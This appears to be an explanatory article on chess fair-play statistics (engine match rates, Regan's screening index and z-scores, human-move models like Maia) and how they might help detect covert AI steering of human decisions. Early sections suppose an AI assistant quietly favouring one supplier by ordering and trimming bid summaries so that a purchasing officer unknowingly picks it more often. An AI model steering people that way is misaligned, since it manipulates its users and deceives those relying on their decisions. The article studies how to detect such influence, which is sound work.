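# Detecting undisclosed AI influence on human decisions with chess fair-play statistics

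## What chess bodies detect, and what covert AI steering is

Chess fair-play statistics are methods for judging, from the moves alone, whether a player had help from a computer. Computer programs now play far better than any person, so a player who copies one tends to match its moves more often and err less than someone of the same strength playing alone. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) treats a large enough difference as grounds for presuming the player cheated.

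People who rely on a decision may not know that an AI system influenced it, and sometimes the person who made the decision doesn't know either. The second case is covert steering, in which an AI system moves a person's choices toward an option it favours without that person or those relying on the decision knowing. No detector of covert steering built from chess methods appears to have been published. Chess is still a sensible place to start because its officials have had to state what they measure, what they expect from an honest player, and how large a deviation justifies a penalty.

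### Engines, ratings and centipawns

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and picks moves. Stockfish, a free engine that regularly wins the engine championships, does this by search. It tries the available moves and the opponent's replies to each, and gives every resulting position a score. Then it works backwards from the scores, assuming that each side will choose its best move, to rank the moves available now. It repeats the search one half-move (one player's turn) deeper, then deeper again. There are too many lines to follow them all, so the program drops or shortens most of the unpromising ones and extends the important ones, such as checks. The ranking can change as the search goes on, so anyone who compares a person's moves with an engine's has to fix in advance how long the engine runs.

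Players' strength has its own scale, the Elo rating, a number computed from past results. The difference between two ratings predicts the score of a game between them, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 0.76. In *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess* (2024), Kenneth Regan puts a bright beginner at 1000, a good club player at 1600, a master at 2200 and a world-championship contender at 2800. Regan is the University at Buffalo computer scientist whose statistical model FIDE uses. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen as the top-rated human, at 2804 in December 2026.

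Regan's figure for Stockfish 16 is 3544. Under the formula, those two ratings mean Carlsen should score a little over one point in a hundred games. This is only a rough guide, because engines earn their ratings against other engines, and ratings from separate pools of players aren't comparable. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, rating the engine on a human scale is almost impossible, since a person would first have to take at least a handful of wins and draws from it. The gap also keeps growing. In its developers' tests, Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over the previous version, which could already beat any human even on old or low-end hardware.

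Engines evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +100 traditionally meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. Stockfish's developers have since tied the scale to results, so +100 now means the engine has a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Centipawn loss is more useful for judging people. It measures how much worse a move is than the engine's best one. If the best move is worth +40 and the player chooses a move worth +10, the loss is 30.

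Human moves are compared with a chess engine's choices partly because the engine is much stronger, so when it disagrees with a grandmaster, the engine is probably right. It also assigns a value to each alternative, which separates a near miss from a blunder, and applies the same procedure to every player. For detection, it matters more that the engine is also what cheats copy. In *From ‘toilet-gate’ to anal beads*, a 2022 interview in Buffalo's student newspaper, The Spectrum, Regan says that measuring a player's agreement with the computer, and the size of the errors when the player departs from it, is directly tied to the way cheating works. In chess, the best available move and the move a hidden adviser would suggest are practically the same, so a single ranking of moves can measure both the quality of a player's moves and how closely they match the adviser's.

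### Who polices engine use

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) cover every in-person ("over-the-board") game that counts toward a FIDE rating, along with official FIDE competitions online. FIDE may also monitor private online events that offer prize money or attract top players. The regulations define cheating as the deliberate use, during a game, of electronic devices or other sources of information or advice, and they treat attempts as cheating too. They also cover match-fixing and other manipulation, which is a separate problem. A Fair Play Commission investigates, then votes on whether to send the case to an Ethics and Disciplinary Commission for judgement. National federations handle many of the cases from lesser tournaments.

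*Arbiters Corner April 2025* (Regan, 2025) describes FIDE's two stages of testing. The first is a screening test, which compares each player's moves with broad averages for the player's rating, and officials use it to decide where to look. The second is a full test, which calculates what to expect in the particular positions the player faced, and only this test can support a statistical judgement.

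The big playing sites police themselves. Chess.com's *Fair Play Policy* (2024) has as its main rule "All of your moves must be your own", and the company reserves the right to close an account when it determines, or merely suspects, a violation. It operates on a very different scale from FIDE. Chess.com's *Fair Play Update* (2026) reports 130,000 accounts closed in March 2026, including 18 held by players with titles such as grandmaster. Some of those closures may not have involved an engine, since the policy also bars account sharing and rating manipulation.

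Lichess' *Fair Play* rules are just as strict about games between people, and they ban tips from human commenters on a player's video stream. But they allow engines in games against the site's own computer opponent and opening books in correspondence games. A player's match rate, the share of moves that equal the engine's first choice, can be just as high whether or not the site permits an engine in that game. The match rate is therefore evidence of influence, but whether that influence was an offence depends on the site's rules.

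### Three kinds of undisclosed influence

Most chess fair-play cases involve a person who secretly seeks a machine's help. At the 2010 Chess Olympiad, a FIDE team event, the French grandmaster Sébastien Feller took move suggestions from a computer program. Oxera's *Computer move?* recounts that Feller lost a gold medal because of the guilty verdict. Such a player knows where the moves came from and hides this from opponents and arbiters.

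Other people take advice from an AI system openly but do not tell those who rely on the result. For example, an investment adviser might consult the firm's AI system for picking funds in front of colleagues, then send a client a recommendation that does not mention it. The client takes the recommendation for the adviser's own judgement and may be paying for it on that understanding. Whether this is misconduct depends on what the firm has promised and what its regulator requires.

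AI can also influence a person without their noticing. Suppose a purchasing officer asks an AI assistant to summarise competing suppliers' bids, and the assistant keeps putting one supplier first and describing its weak points in fewer words. Over a year, the officer picks that supplier more often than they otherwise would have, but could honestly swear that every choice was independent. This is covert steering, and the supplier is the favoured option, meaning the one the AI system pushes towards, whether or not it is the best.

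Chess officials built their statistics for cases like Feller's, and some of the rules around those statistics do not fit the purchasing officer. FIDE's definition requires deliberate use. The officer used the assistant deliberately, but to save reading time, and never intended it to choose the supplier. Any fault would lie with the assistant or with whoever built or configured it, so an investigator would have to test the system's influence rather than the officer's honesty.

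The supporting evidence also differs. FIDE's investigators weigh physical and observational evidence, such as a hidden phone or an earpiece, alongside the statistics. A search of the purchasing officer would find only ordinary office software, and the officer, if questioned, would sincerely deny it. The assistant's logs might help, if somebody kept them. Without them, investigators would have to rely far more on the pattern of choices, which is the evidence chess officials are most reluctant to rely on alone.

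### Better play and pushed choices

The deepest difference between engine use and covert steering is their effect on the quality of decisions. Someone who uses an engine plays better than expected, and the chess test is designed to detect that improvement. Oxera, an economics consultancy, explains that if Regan's estimate of the rating implied by a set of moves is far above the player's actual rating, the moves may be too good to be the player's own. A steered person may decide better than before, worse, or equally well, depending on how good the favoured option is, so there is no consistent improvement to detect.

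Suppose the purchasing officer faces 100 choices between supplier A and supplier B, and would pick A in 50 of them without the assistant. Under steering, the officer picks A 65 times. If A had the better bid in all 15 of the choices that changed, the officer makes 15 more good decisions, and if A had the worse bid in all 15, the officer makes 15 fewer. If A was better in about half of them, the gains and losses roughly cancel, and an auditor who grades the year's decisions for quality would find nothing unusual.

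Counting the choices for A works better. If each unaided choice is like a fair coin flip, the total over 100 choices has a standard deviation of 5, so 65 is three standard deviations above the expected 50. By Regan's table, that is roughly a 1-in-740 result. But the auditor had to know before counting that A was the supplier to watch and that 50 was the right number to expect. In chess cases, investigators always look for the engine's best moves and base the expected number on the player's rating. An investigator of covert steering may not know which option is favoured or how often people would choose it unaided. Searching many suppliers afterwards for the favoured one would also turn up some excesses by chance.

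### What the chess test relies on

Regan told The Spectrum that this general type of model, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome of a decision, suits every walk of life, from shoppers choosing a toothbrush to insurers estimating storm damage. The mathematics probably does carry over easily, but the chess test also relies on four things that chess happens to supply.

1. It has a yardstick. The engine values the alternatives in each position, and neither the player nor the accuser has any say in those values.

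2. It has an unaided baseline, meaning the probabilities with which a person would choose each option without AI help or influence. Regan fitted the model to in-person games from 2010 to 2019, in narrow bands of rating, so that it projects what a player of a given strength would do alone. On average a player rated 1400 should match Stockfish 16 on about 39% of moves, one near 2100 on about 50%, and one rated 2800 on about 61%.

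3. It has many comparable decisions. Only 22 percentage points separate a modest club player from the best in the world, and in a short run of moves luck easily covers part of that distance. Treat the moves as coin flips again. A 2100 player who suddenly performed like a 2800 would match on 61 of 100 moves where 50 were due, a little over two standard deviations too many. That can happen to an honest player in a good week. Over 400 moves the same improvement would give 244 matches against an expected 200. The standard deviation grows only to 10, so the excess is now 4.4 standard deviations, and luck becomes a poor explanation. (Real moves are not quite independent, and Regan's model corrects for this.) Someone who copied every move would stand out much sooner.

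4. It has a rule for turning a score into a finding. FIDE expresses the result of the full test as a z-score, the distance between the observed total and its expected value in standard deviations. Above a published threshold the regulations presume cheating, and in any disciplinary proceedings the player must rebut the presumption. A lower score can only support other evidence.

That rule depends on distinguishing a flag from a finding. A flag is a statistical alarm that calls for inquiry, while a finding is a formal decision that a violation occurred. Regan's full test reports z-scores, but his screening test uses a scale on which 50 is normal and 5 is one standard deviation, like the number of heads in 100 coin flips. He chose this scale partly to remind arbiters that a high screening score is not yet a judgement.

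## Counting how often a player agrees with the engine

A screening score uses two tallies: how often the player chose the engine's top move, and how much the player's other moves lost in the engine's evaluation. Anyone with a free engine and a record of the games can compute both. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide which moves to count and how long to run the engine, and to make sure people settle these choices before they see the games.

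### Making the count

The analyst first chooses an engine and a search depth, which is the number of half-moves the engine looks ahead. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, ran Rybka 3, a leading engine of the time, to depth 13. Deeper searches take longer. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, ran Stockfish 6 to depth 20 on 270 million positions, at about six seconds each. One computer would have needed around 50 years, so they spread the work over a computing grid for two months.

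Next the analyst drops the moves that reveal little about the player. Players memorise openings, so Regan and Haworth begin counting at move 9. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), a study of programs that predict human moves, discards only the first five moves by each player. Regan and Haworth also leave out positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead.

Suppose ten moves remain. Six match the engine's first choice, and the other four lose 5, 10, 25 and 80 centipawns. The match rate is 60%. The average loss is 120 / 10 = 12 centipawns, since each match counts as a loss of zero.

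In about 8–10% of positions, according to Regan, several moves tie for the best value. The engine lists one of them first, and under a strict count, a player who chooses another does not match the engine. Regan therefore keeps a second count in which any of the tied moves is a match.

Centipawn losses need adjusting too, because they depend on the state of the game. Regan and Haworth found that, in many events, the same players lost 60–70% more centipawns per move when they were half a pawn ahead than when the position was level. It seemed strange to infer that the players were playing that much worse, so the researchers scaled down losses in lopsided positions. *Ailed* (2026), a paper on an engine that imitates a player's moods, reports that people rated around 1100 also lose more centipawns per move in online games when they are behind, and attributes this to harder positions.

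Both measures track playing strength. In the games from 2006 to 2009 that Regan and Haworth analyzed, players rated near 2700 matched Rybka on 56.3% of moves and lost an average of 5.6 centipawns a move, while players near 1600 matched it on 42.9% and lost 13.7. Those norms hold only for Rybka at that depth. Engines evaluate positions on different scales, as Regan explains in the blog post *when data serves turkey* (2016), so an analyst can't measure a loss with one engine and judge it by a norm from another.

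### Scores of 60, 65 and 70

Regan's screening test turns the tallies into a number called the Raw Outlier Index. Easy positions help explain why the expected match rate rises only from 39% to 61% between ratings of 1400 and 2800. Regan (2025) points out in *Prof. Regan's statistical system* that if 20% of positions have a forced or obvious best move, the expected rate on the rest rises from almost 25% to just over 50%.

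The index uses the coin-flip scale described earlier, measured from what the player's rating predicts:

index = 50 + 5 × (standard deviations above expectation)

A 2100 player is expected to match the engine on about 50 of 100 moves. Over that many moves, the player's index for matches is nearly equal to the match count, so 61 matches give a score of about 61. The earlier example of 244 matches in 400 moves has the same 61% match rate but would give a score of 72.

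Regan puts centipawn loss on the same scale. The expected values and spreads come from large collections of in-person games, which for slow chess are the FIDE Olympiads of 2010 to 2018. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, prefers to have about 100 moves, usually four games, before screening anyone.

| Score | Standard deviations above expectation | Natural frequency of a score this high | What Regan suggests |
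|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 1 in 44 | Below 60, officials may dismiss a complaint unless they have more specific evidence. Above it, they may look further. |
| 65 | 3 | 1 in 741 | Amber alert. Arbiters pay closer attention to the player and to spectators. |
| 70 | 4 | 1 in 31,574 | Orange. Officials can ask for the full test, for instance if the player is among the leaders. |

The frequencies assume a bell curve, and extreme scores may be more common in practice. In 2023 Regan's screening test produced a score of 75, five standard deviations above average, for a player rated in the 1400s who won only four points from nine games. Under a bell curve, a score that high should occur about once in 3.5 million performances, and FIDE's prize-giving events produce roughly 100,000 performances a year. A run of easy positions is one possible explanation, since the test doesn't account for the difficulty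 of a player's games.

### Matches that mean little

Regan and Haworth give an invented example of a match with the engine from which an investigator can learn almost nothing. White captures a pawn with a knight, giving check, but the move is a blunder that lowers White's evaluation by nearly three pawns. Black has three legal replies. One takes the knight, and the other two are each worse by more than nine pawns. Black takes the knight, as almost anyone would, and scores a match.

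A game full of such exchanges can push an honest player's score well above 60. When Regan runs the full test on players with high screening scores, he most often finds that their positions were more clear-cut than usual. The full test adjusts for this by raising the expected number of matches in such games, and the result often drops back into the normal range.

Opponents' blunders also raise suspicion when they let a player beat several people rated 300 points higher. Regan's screening reports therefore include the opponents' pooled figures. These often show that the opponents made more mistakes than usual, and the winner's own score may be normal.

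Opening preparation can raise a player's agreement with the engine even after the analyst drops the first eight moves. Studying with a computer before a game is legal, and Regan says in the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022) that the world's top players all do it, partly to find traps for particular rivals. A player may still be following this preparation at move 15. An analyst can search a database for the first move that doesn't appear in earlier games, but an idea that the player prepared at home and had never used will also look new.

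### Choosing the engine or the moves afterwards

An engine revises its move values as it searches, but they have mostly settled by about depth 20, according to Regan's blog post *depth of satisficing* (2015). An accuser watching the analysis on a screen may count a match if the engine ranked the player's move first at any moment, whereas the screening test uses the same stopping rule for everyone. Regan runs the engine long enough for its choice to settle, but not much longer than a cheater could plausibly have run it.

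Using several engines inflates the count in a similar way. Let's Check, a tool in ChessBase's software, counts a match when any engine in a group chose the player's move. Albert Silver, writing for ChessBase (2022), gives the example of a player who agrees with Stockfish on five moves out of ten. If another engine chose two of the player's other moves, the score rises to seven. Silver ran the tool on the 2022 Sinquefield Cup, an elite tournament, and found a 100% game by the American grandmaster Wesley So. He found several more among about 150 games from 1999 and 2000.

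Silver also showed how to produce a perfect score. One game by the former world champion Garry Kasparov scored 90%, and no engine in the group had chosen his sixteenth move. Silver tried other engines until one chose that move, then added it to the group. In the Los Angeles Times interview, Regan said the tool behind the 2022 accusations against the grandmaster Hans Niemann had "huge positive bias" towards finding cheating.

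Accusers can also choose which moves to count after seeing the games. If each move by an honest 2100 player is treated as an independent 50% chance of matching the engine, the chance of matching on ten particular moves named in advance is 1 in 1,024. But the chance of at least one run of ten matches somewhere in 300 moves is about 13%. Someone who finds such a run and then quotes the 1-in-1,024 figure makes an ordinary tournament look like strong evidence of cheating. By default, Regan counts every move from move 9 to move 60.

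Access to an engine doesn't seem to make people much better at detecting cheating in individual games. *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, a Chess.com article, describes an experiment in which David Smerdon showed seven games to more than 4,000 people. They saw an engine's evaluation after every move and could consult other engines. When asked whether one of the players was cheating, they answered correctly about 54% of the time.

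### High agreement before engines existed

Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015), in *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*, studied how closely honest people can match an engine by searching for suspicious-looking games among ones that nobody could have played with an engine's help. According to *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), a chess blogger's account of the paper, they sampled 70,000 games played up to 1950 and 50,000 from then until 2005, and used a larger database of 7 million games to find where each sampled game left known opening moves. They counted matches with the engine from that point.

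The researchers first ran Stockfish 3 to depth 8 on all 120,000 games. They then analyzed about 25,000 of the most suspicious at depth 10, and kept narrowing the list until 250 games were left for analysis at depth 22.

The University of Kent's page *A UCI-based Chess Game Analyser* describes free software that computes two figures for each player. The coincidence value is the share of moves, after the known opening, that the engine rates equal to its preferred move, so it handles ties more fairly than a plain match rate. The average error is the mean centipawn loss over the same moves. In the page's sample output, a player in a 2002 game has 22 counted moves, a coincidence value of 0.41 and an average error of about 19.

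Some of the old games looked far more suspicious than that. In New York in 1889, Max Weiss played 26 consecutive moves that the engine rated perfect, starting with his first move outside known theory. In 1857, Paul Morphy followed known moves until move 14 and then played ten perfect ones. Four of Weiss's first seven counted moves were captures, which are often easy to find, so it would be wrong to treat each move as a coin flip, which would give a run as long as his a probability of about 1 in 67 million.

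Oxera reports that the study would have marked at least 92 players as suspicious and attributes this result to Regan's system. But Barnes and Hernandez-Castro used their own two measures, so the figure is little evidence of how often Regan's tests go wrong. If each of the 92 was one side of one game, the rate was about 1 in 2,600. The old masterpieces show that honest games can be this close to engine play, but not how common such games are today, when players train with engines and know far more opening theory.

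Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that it is generally unsafe to treat the moves of a single game, on their own, as evidence of cheating. They also showed that a game has no definitive agreement score. The score changes with search depth, and it can change between identical runs if the engine splits its search across several processor threads. The blogger reports that only single-threaded analysis gave repeatable results, so anyone who wants others to check a count should fix the number of threads along with the engine and depth.

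*On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) cites the paper for the pitfalls of relying on engine agreement alone, including selective evidence, repeated testing and the effect of context.

### What the average leaves out

Consider two invented players, A and B, over 100 counted moves each. They have the same match rate and the same average loss.

| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves matching the engine | 50 | 50 |
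| Small losses | 50 moves losing 30 centipawns each | 45 moves losing 4 centipawns each |
| Large losses | None | 5 moves losing 264 centipawns each |
| Average loss | 15 centipawns | 15 centipawns |
| Standard deviation of the losses | 15 centipawns | 57 centipawns |

A makes small errors steadily and never blunders. B plays almost perfectly except on five moves, each of which loses more than two and a half pawns. B's average loss on the other 95 moves is 1.9 centipawns. As a rough illustration, ChessBase's Silver, a strong amateur, suggested a loss of 15 centipawns a move for his own play and 2 for a top grandmaster's. B therefore looks like an elite player except on those five moves, which look like a beginner's.

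Most honest players have distributions shaped somewhat like B's, since people find many good moves and occasionally miss something big. B may have run short of time, or may have had help on most moves and lost it on five. The distribution doesn't show which explanation is right, but an investigator can use it to find the five positions to examine, which can't be identified from the average. It also shows that A played 100 moves without one serious mistake, which is odd.

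The Kent software prints the standard deviation beside the average for each player. Regan keeps separate counts of small slips, errors of at least one pawn and errors of at least two pawns. Champions also differ in the kinds of errors they make. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first at Montreal in 1979 with 12 points from 18 games. Regan estimates that Karpov was better at telling apart moves of nearly equal value, while Tal was better at avoiding large errors.

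Even a full distribution of errors doesn't show which positions the errors came in. If B's blunders came in the five hardest positions, they are easy to forgive. If they came in the five easiest instead, every figure in the table would be the same, even though B would be finding the hard moves and missing the simple ones.

In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) prove that every total of matches or losses has this limitation, including the z-score Regan computes from matches. They propose a measure of whether good moves tend to follow difficult positions, as they might if a player consulted an engine when stuck. They tested it on simulated assisted and honest games with similar match rates. In a random pair of one assisted and one honest game, the assisted game had the more suspicious score 53% of the time when the help was slight, barely better than guessing, and 71% of the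 time when it was heavy. Even a measure designed to catch this pattern therefore needs many games.

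## Modelling the moves an unaided player would choose

Unlike screening, the full test predicts how an honest player with a given rating would move in each position of the games under investigation. It uses the rating and the engine's values for the legal moves to assign a probability to every move. Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choices gives the expected number of matches with the engine.

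Regan's model receives only the player's rating, the engine's list of values for each position, and a record of how those values changed as the engine searched deeper. The model has no information about the pieces or the board.

### Turning values into probabilities

People find the best move more often when it stands out. Regan and Haworth reason that if five moves have almost the same value and all the others are much worse, each of the five should have a probability near 20%. The model therefore needs a value for every reasonable move, which makes it slow to run. In their 2011 study, Rybka evaluated up to 50 moves per position and took six to eight hours per game.

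Economists already had a standard way to turn values into probabilities. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, gives the example of work by Daniel McFadden and colleagues on how people choose to travel to downtown San Francisco, where the value of each route depends on its time and cost. In this log-linear model, p₁ is the probability of the best option, pᵢ is the probability of another option, and δᵢ is how much less that option is worth:

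log(1/pᵢ) − log(1/p₁) = βδᵢ, so pᵢ = p₁ × exp(−βδᵢ)

The number β sets how strongly people respond to differences in value. Regan's model takes the logarithm twice:

log(1/pᵢ) / log(1/p₁) = exp(βδᵢ), so pᵢ = p₁ ^ exp(βδᵢ)

The first formula makes each probability a multiple of p₁, and the second makes it a power of p₁. Under the second, a move for which exp(βδᵢ) is 3 has probability p₁³. If the best move has a probability of 0.6, this move has a probability of 0.6³, or about 0.22, so people choose it roughly a third as often as the best move. In a position with more good alternatives, where the best move has a probability of only 0.3, a move with the same exponent has a probability of 0.3³, or 0.027, so people choose it less than a tenth as often as the best move. Under the log-linear formula, that fraction would be the same in both positions.

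Regan uses the second formula because it fits better. The fitted log-linear model grossly underestimates how often people play the second- and third-best moves, while the fitted double-log model does so only slightly. With either formula, the computer finds p₁ by requiring the probabilities to add up to 1.

### Sensitivity, consistency and heave

Two numbers describing the player replace β:

pᵢ = p₁ ^ exp((δᵢ/s)^c)

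The first parameter, s, is sensitivity. The formula divides each loss of value by s, so a player with a lower s responds to smaller differences in value and plays better. The second, c, is consistency. A higher c sharply lowers the probability of moves that lose much more than s, so it describes a player who avoids serious errors.

Each loss δᵢ includes the adjustment for lopsided positions described earlier. Regan and Haworth measure the loss on the curve ln(1 + v), where v is the size of the advantage in pawns. Slipping from a level position to 0.2 pawns behind counts as 0.18, but slipping from 1 pawn ahead to 0.8 ahead counts as only 0.11.

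The example below applies the formula to an invented position with three legal moves, using values of s and c that Regan and Haworth fitted to games from 2006 to 2009. They found s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 for players rated 2700, and s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 for players rated 1600.

| Move | Engine value in pawns | Probability at 2700 | Probability at 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.00 | 67% | 59% |
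| Second | −0.10 | 31% | 31% |
| Third | −0.50 | 2% | 10% |

Both players choose the second move equally often. The stronger player gains almost entirely by avoiding the third.

With only s and c, the engine's first choice always has the highest probability, since its loss is zero. But people fall into traps, playing moves that look strong a few half-moves ahead but turn out to be weak. Regan's third parameter, h for "heave", allows for this. The model replaces δᵢ with δᵢ − hρᵢ, where ρᵢ depends on the move's values at shallower search depths and is higher for moves that look tempting at those depths. A player with a higher h is more easily drawn to such moves. Regan reports that using the shallow values makes some inferior move the most likely choice in about 15% of positions, and that the model then predicts the actual move 2–3 percentage points more often.

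The third parameter, h, has been hard to fit. In a May 2024 lecture, Regan said that h made the model unstable. He had replaced it with a parameter called ev, which he adjusts until the model predicts the right number of matches, counting any move tied for best as a match. His October 2024 slides list h again, but with tight limits on its value.

### Fitting the model and running it backwards

To fit the parameters for a rating level, Regan has a computer try different values until the model's expected number of matches, number of matches counting ties, and total loss equal, on average, those of actual players at that level. The expected number of matches is the sum of p₁ over all positions. The expected loss is the sum, over all positions and all moves, of each move's probability times its scaled loss.

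A more common statistical method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters that give the highest probability to the moves people played. Regan and Haworth tried it in 2011 and found that the resulting match rates and average losses were badly wrong. They settled on a third method, which fits the model at a range of percentiles. For players rated 2700, it projected a match rate of 56.2%, against an actual 56.3%. For players rated 1900, it projected 46.5%, against an actual 45.0%. Projecting too high a match rate favours the accused, because a player's actual rate must then be higher before it looks unusual.

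Regan also runs the process backwards to estimate how strongly someone played, whatever the results of the games. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, calls this estimate an Intrinsic Performance Rating and computes it as follows:

1. Fit s and c to the moves under study.
2. Apply those values to a fixed set of reference positions, from world championship events of 2005 to 2007, and calculate the average scaled loss that such a player would have there.
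3. Convert that loss to a rating with the line 3571 − 15,413 × average loss.

An average loss of 0.0572 gives a rating of 2689, and perfect play gives 3571. The second step compares players on the same positions, whether their own games were easy or hard. The constants apply only to Rybka at depth 13.

These ratings are imprecise when they are based on few moves. From 133 moves that Augustus Mongredien played against Paul Morphy in 1859, Regan estimates a rating of 1194, with a 95% range from 302 to 2086. For almost 52,000 moves from elite tournaments, the range shrinks to 2721–2762, and the players' average official rating was 2760. For the 1979 Montreal tournament, Regan's later model gives Karpov a rating of 2625 ± 155 and Tal 2730 ± 185, although Karpov's official rating was higher, at 2705 to Tal's 2615. The margins are too wide to determine who played better. Even a precise estimate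 measures only accuracy, and Regan cautions that it may undervalue a player who sets opponents difficult problems.

### Three tests and a worked z-score

FIDE names three tests in its regulations. Move-Matching uses the strict count of agreements with the engine, and the Equal-top value test uses the count that accepts tied moves. Average Scaled Difference compares the player's scaled losses with the losses the model projects. Each test produces its own z-score, and for Move-Matching the formula is

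z = (matches − sum of r) / √(sum of r(1 − r))

where r is the predicted probability of a match in each position. The quantity r(1 − r) is the variance of a single yes-or-no event. It is largest when r is 0.5 and nearly zero when the match is almost certain.

For example, a player might have 100 counted moves. In 20 nearly forced positions, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the player matching the engine's move. In the other 80, the probability is 0.3875. The expected number of matches is 20 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.3875 = 19 + 31 = 50. The variance is 20 × 0.0475 + 80 × 0.2373 = 19.94, so the standard deviation is 4.47. If the player matched the engine 65 times, z = (65 − 50) / 4.47 = 3.36.

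If 50 of the 100 positions are nearly forced and everything else stays the same, the model predicts about 67 matches, with a standard deviation of 3.8, so 65 matches give a z-score of −0.5. The same 65% match rate is now slightly below what an ordinary honest player would achieve.

The z-score of 3.36 is still too high, because the formula treats every move as independent. People follow plans, so someone who finds the right idea on one move is likely to find its continuation on the next. Regan says the dependence is mostly between neighbouring moves and fades quickly within a game. He corrects for it by lowering z by 10–15%, which is equivalent to treating 100 moves as 72 to 81 independent ones. This reduces 3.36 to between 2.9 and 3.0. On the bell curve, a score that high is expected about once in 500 to 800 honest performances, rather than about once in 2,600.

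FIDE says that the three results go into a single overall z-score, but the regulations don't give the weights. Regan has published a general formula for combining two independent z-scores:

z = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

With equal weights, two scores of 3.5 combine into 4.95. Regan's example pairs move quality with data on how a player uses a website, which are separate sources of evidence. FIDE's three tests, however, all use the same moves. A match with the engine's first choice adds to the first two counts and contributes zero loss to the third, so applying this formula as if the tests were independent would exaggerate the evidence. If two tests had a correlation of 0.5, two scores of 3.5 would combine into only 4.04.

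### Checking the model on artificial players

Regan checks the z-scores against what he calls "Frankenstein players", each assembled by drawing games at random from the training data, mostly in sets of 4, 9 or 16. Since nobody presumes that the games involved cheating, the z-scores of millions of such players should follow the bell curve. Regan sets the correction for dependent moves to make them fit the curve, and reports that they do so at all rating levels. He estimates the relative error of the model's probabilities at about 4% for most levels.

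These trials test what Regan calls safety: whether honest players get high scores no more often than the bell curve predicts. They don't test sensitivity, which is whether cheats get high scores. A program that ignored the games and drew each score at random from the bell curve would be perfectly safe, but it could not tell cheats from honest players.

The trials also draw on the same games that Regan used to fit the model. If each artificial player combines games by many people, personal habits average out, so the trials would not show how the test performs on any honest players who consistently agree with engines more than others of the same rating do.

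A more familiar problem is that the rating may be wrong. Young players can improve faster than their official ratings rise, so the model underestimates how often they will match the engine's moves. By Regan's match rates for Stockfish 16, a player of 1400 strength should match on about 39% of moves, and a player of 1700 strength on about 44%. If a junior officially rated 1400 plays honestly at 1700 strength, the z-score will average about 1 over 100 moves, 1.9 over 400 and 2.9 over 900. Collecting more games therefore strengthens the false signal, although it usually protects honest players from bad luck.

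The pandemic made the problem much worse, because official ratings stood still for years while children kept improving online. Regan calls estimating their true growth his most important scientific role since then. His rough formula added expected growth to each young player's rating, and he says it held up for two years with one small revision for preteens. In October 2022 he reduced its projections above 2000. He would have preferred to use comprehensive studies of how young players' ratings normally develop, but none were available. The dispute over Hans Niemann, whose rating rose from 2465 to 2700, also exposed the lack of such studies.

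### Models that learn from human games

Another way to build an unaided baseline is to train a neural network on the moves people played. In 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* introduced Maia, a set of nine networks, each trained on players at one rating level from 1100 to 1900. Each network learns to predict the person's move from the board itself. It can therefore learn that players at a certain level often overlook a particular kind of attack, even when the move values look the same as in an easy position.

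*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one, trained on 169 million Lichess games. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2's aim as matching human play at a given level, mistakes included. The model sorts players into 11 rating categories, the highest of which covers everyone rated 2000 or above. This seriously limits its use in fair-play work, because a strong club player and a grandmaster get the same forecast. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which uses a continuous rating scale instead.

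Monroe and colleagues compared several models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games played in 2022, leaving out the first ten moves and moves made in time trouble. One, Allie, comes from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) and also predicts how long people think and when they resign. Another, GPT-3.5, is a general language model that received the games as text.

| Model | Human moves predicted correctly | Uses earlier moves or positions |
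|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | Yes |
| Allie | 55.7% (55.9% with search) | Yes |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | Yes |

Earlier positions help predict a player's next move because they contain clues to the player's plans. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when they gave Maia-3 the previous seven positions, and that going further back added no significant improvement. Regan's model treats each move separately and corrects the z-score afterwards for dependence between moves, whereas Maia-3 includes some of this dependence in its forecast.

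No model could reach 100% accuracy, since two people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Accuracy also counts only the model's first guess. In a cheating test, it matters more whether moves the model gives a 10% probability are played 10% of the time.

Models trained on human games are worst at predicting the moves of the very strongest players, and accusations of cheating attract the most attention at this level. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) added Stockfish's evaluations to Maia-3 and measured how much its predictions improved. For players rated 2500 to 2800 on Lichess, prediction error, which is higher when the model gives low probabilities to the moves people played, fell by less than 1%. Above 3000 it fell by 22%, and with a small further adjustment for each player's style, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.4%. The engine data helped most where the move Maia-3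 rated most likely failed to a tactic and the player avoided it. Maia-3 on its own therefore underestimates how well elite players calculate, and a test based on it could count this skill as evidence of engine use.

Carlson also found engine play in the records of "human" games. Accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules supplied 12–42% of the raw data for players rated 2800–2900, and 76–98% of the data above 3000. Carlson removed this data before training. Leaving it in would train the model on a good deal of engine play, and real engine use would then look normal. The remaining data may still include games by cheats whom Lichess never caught.

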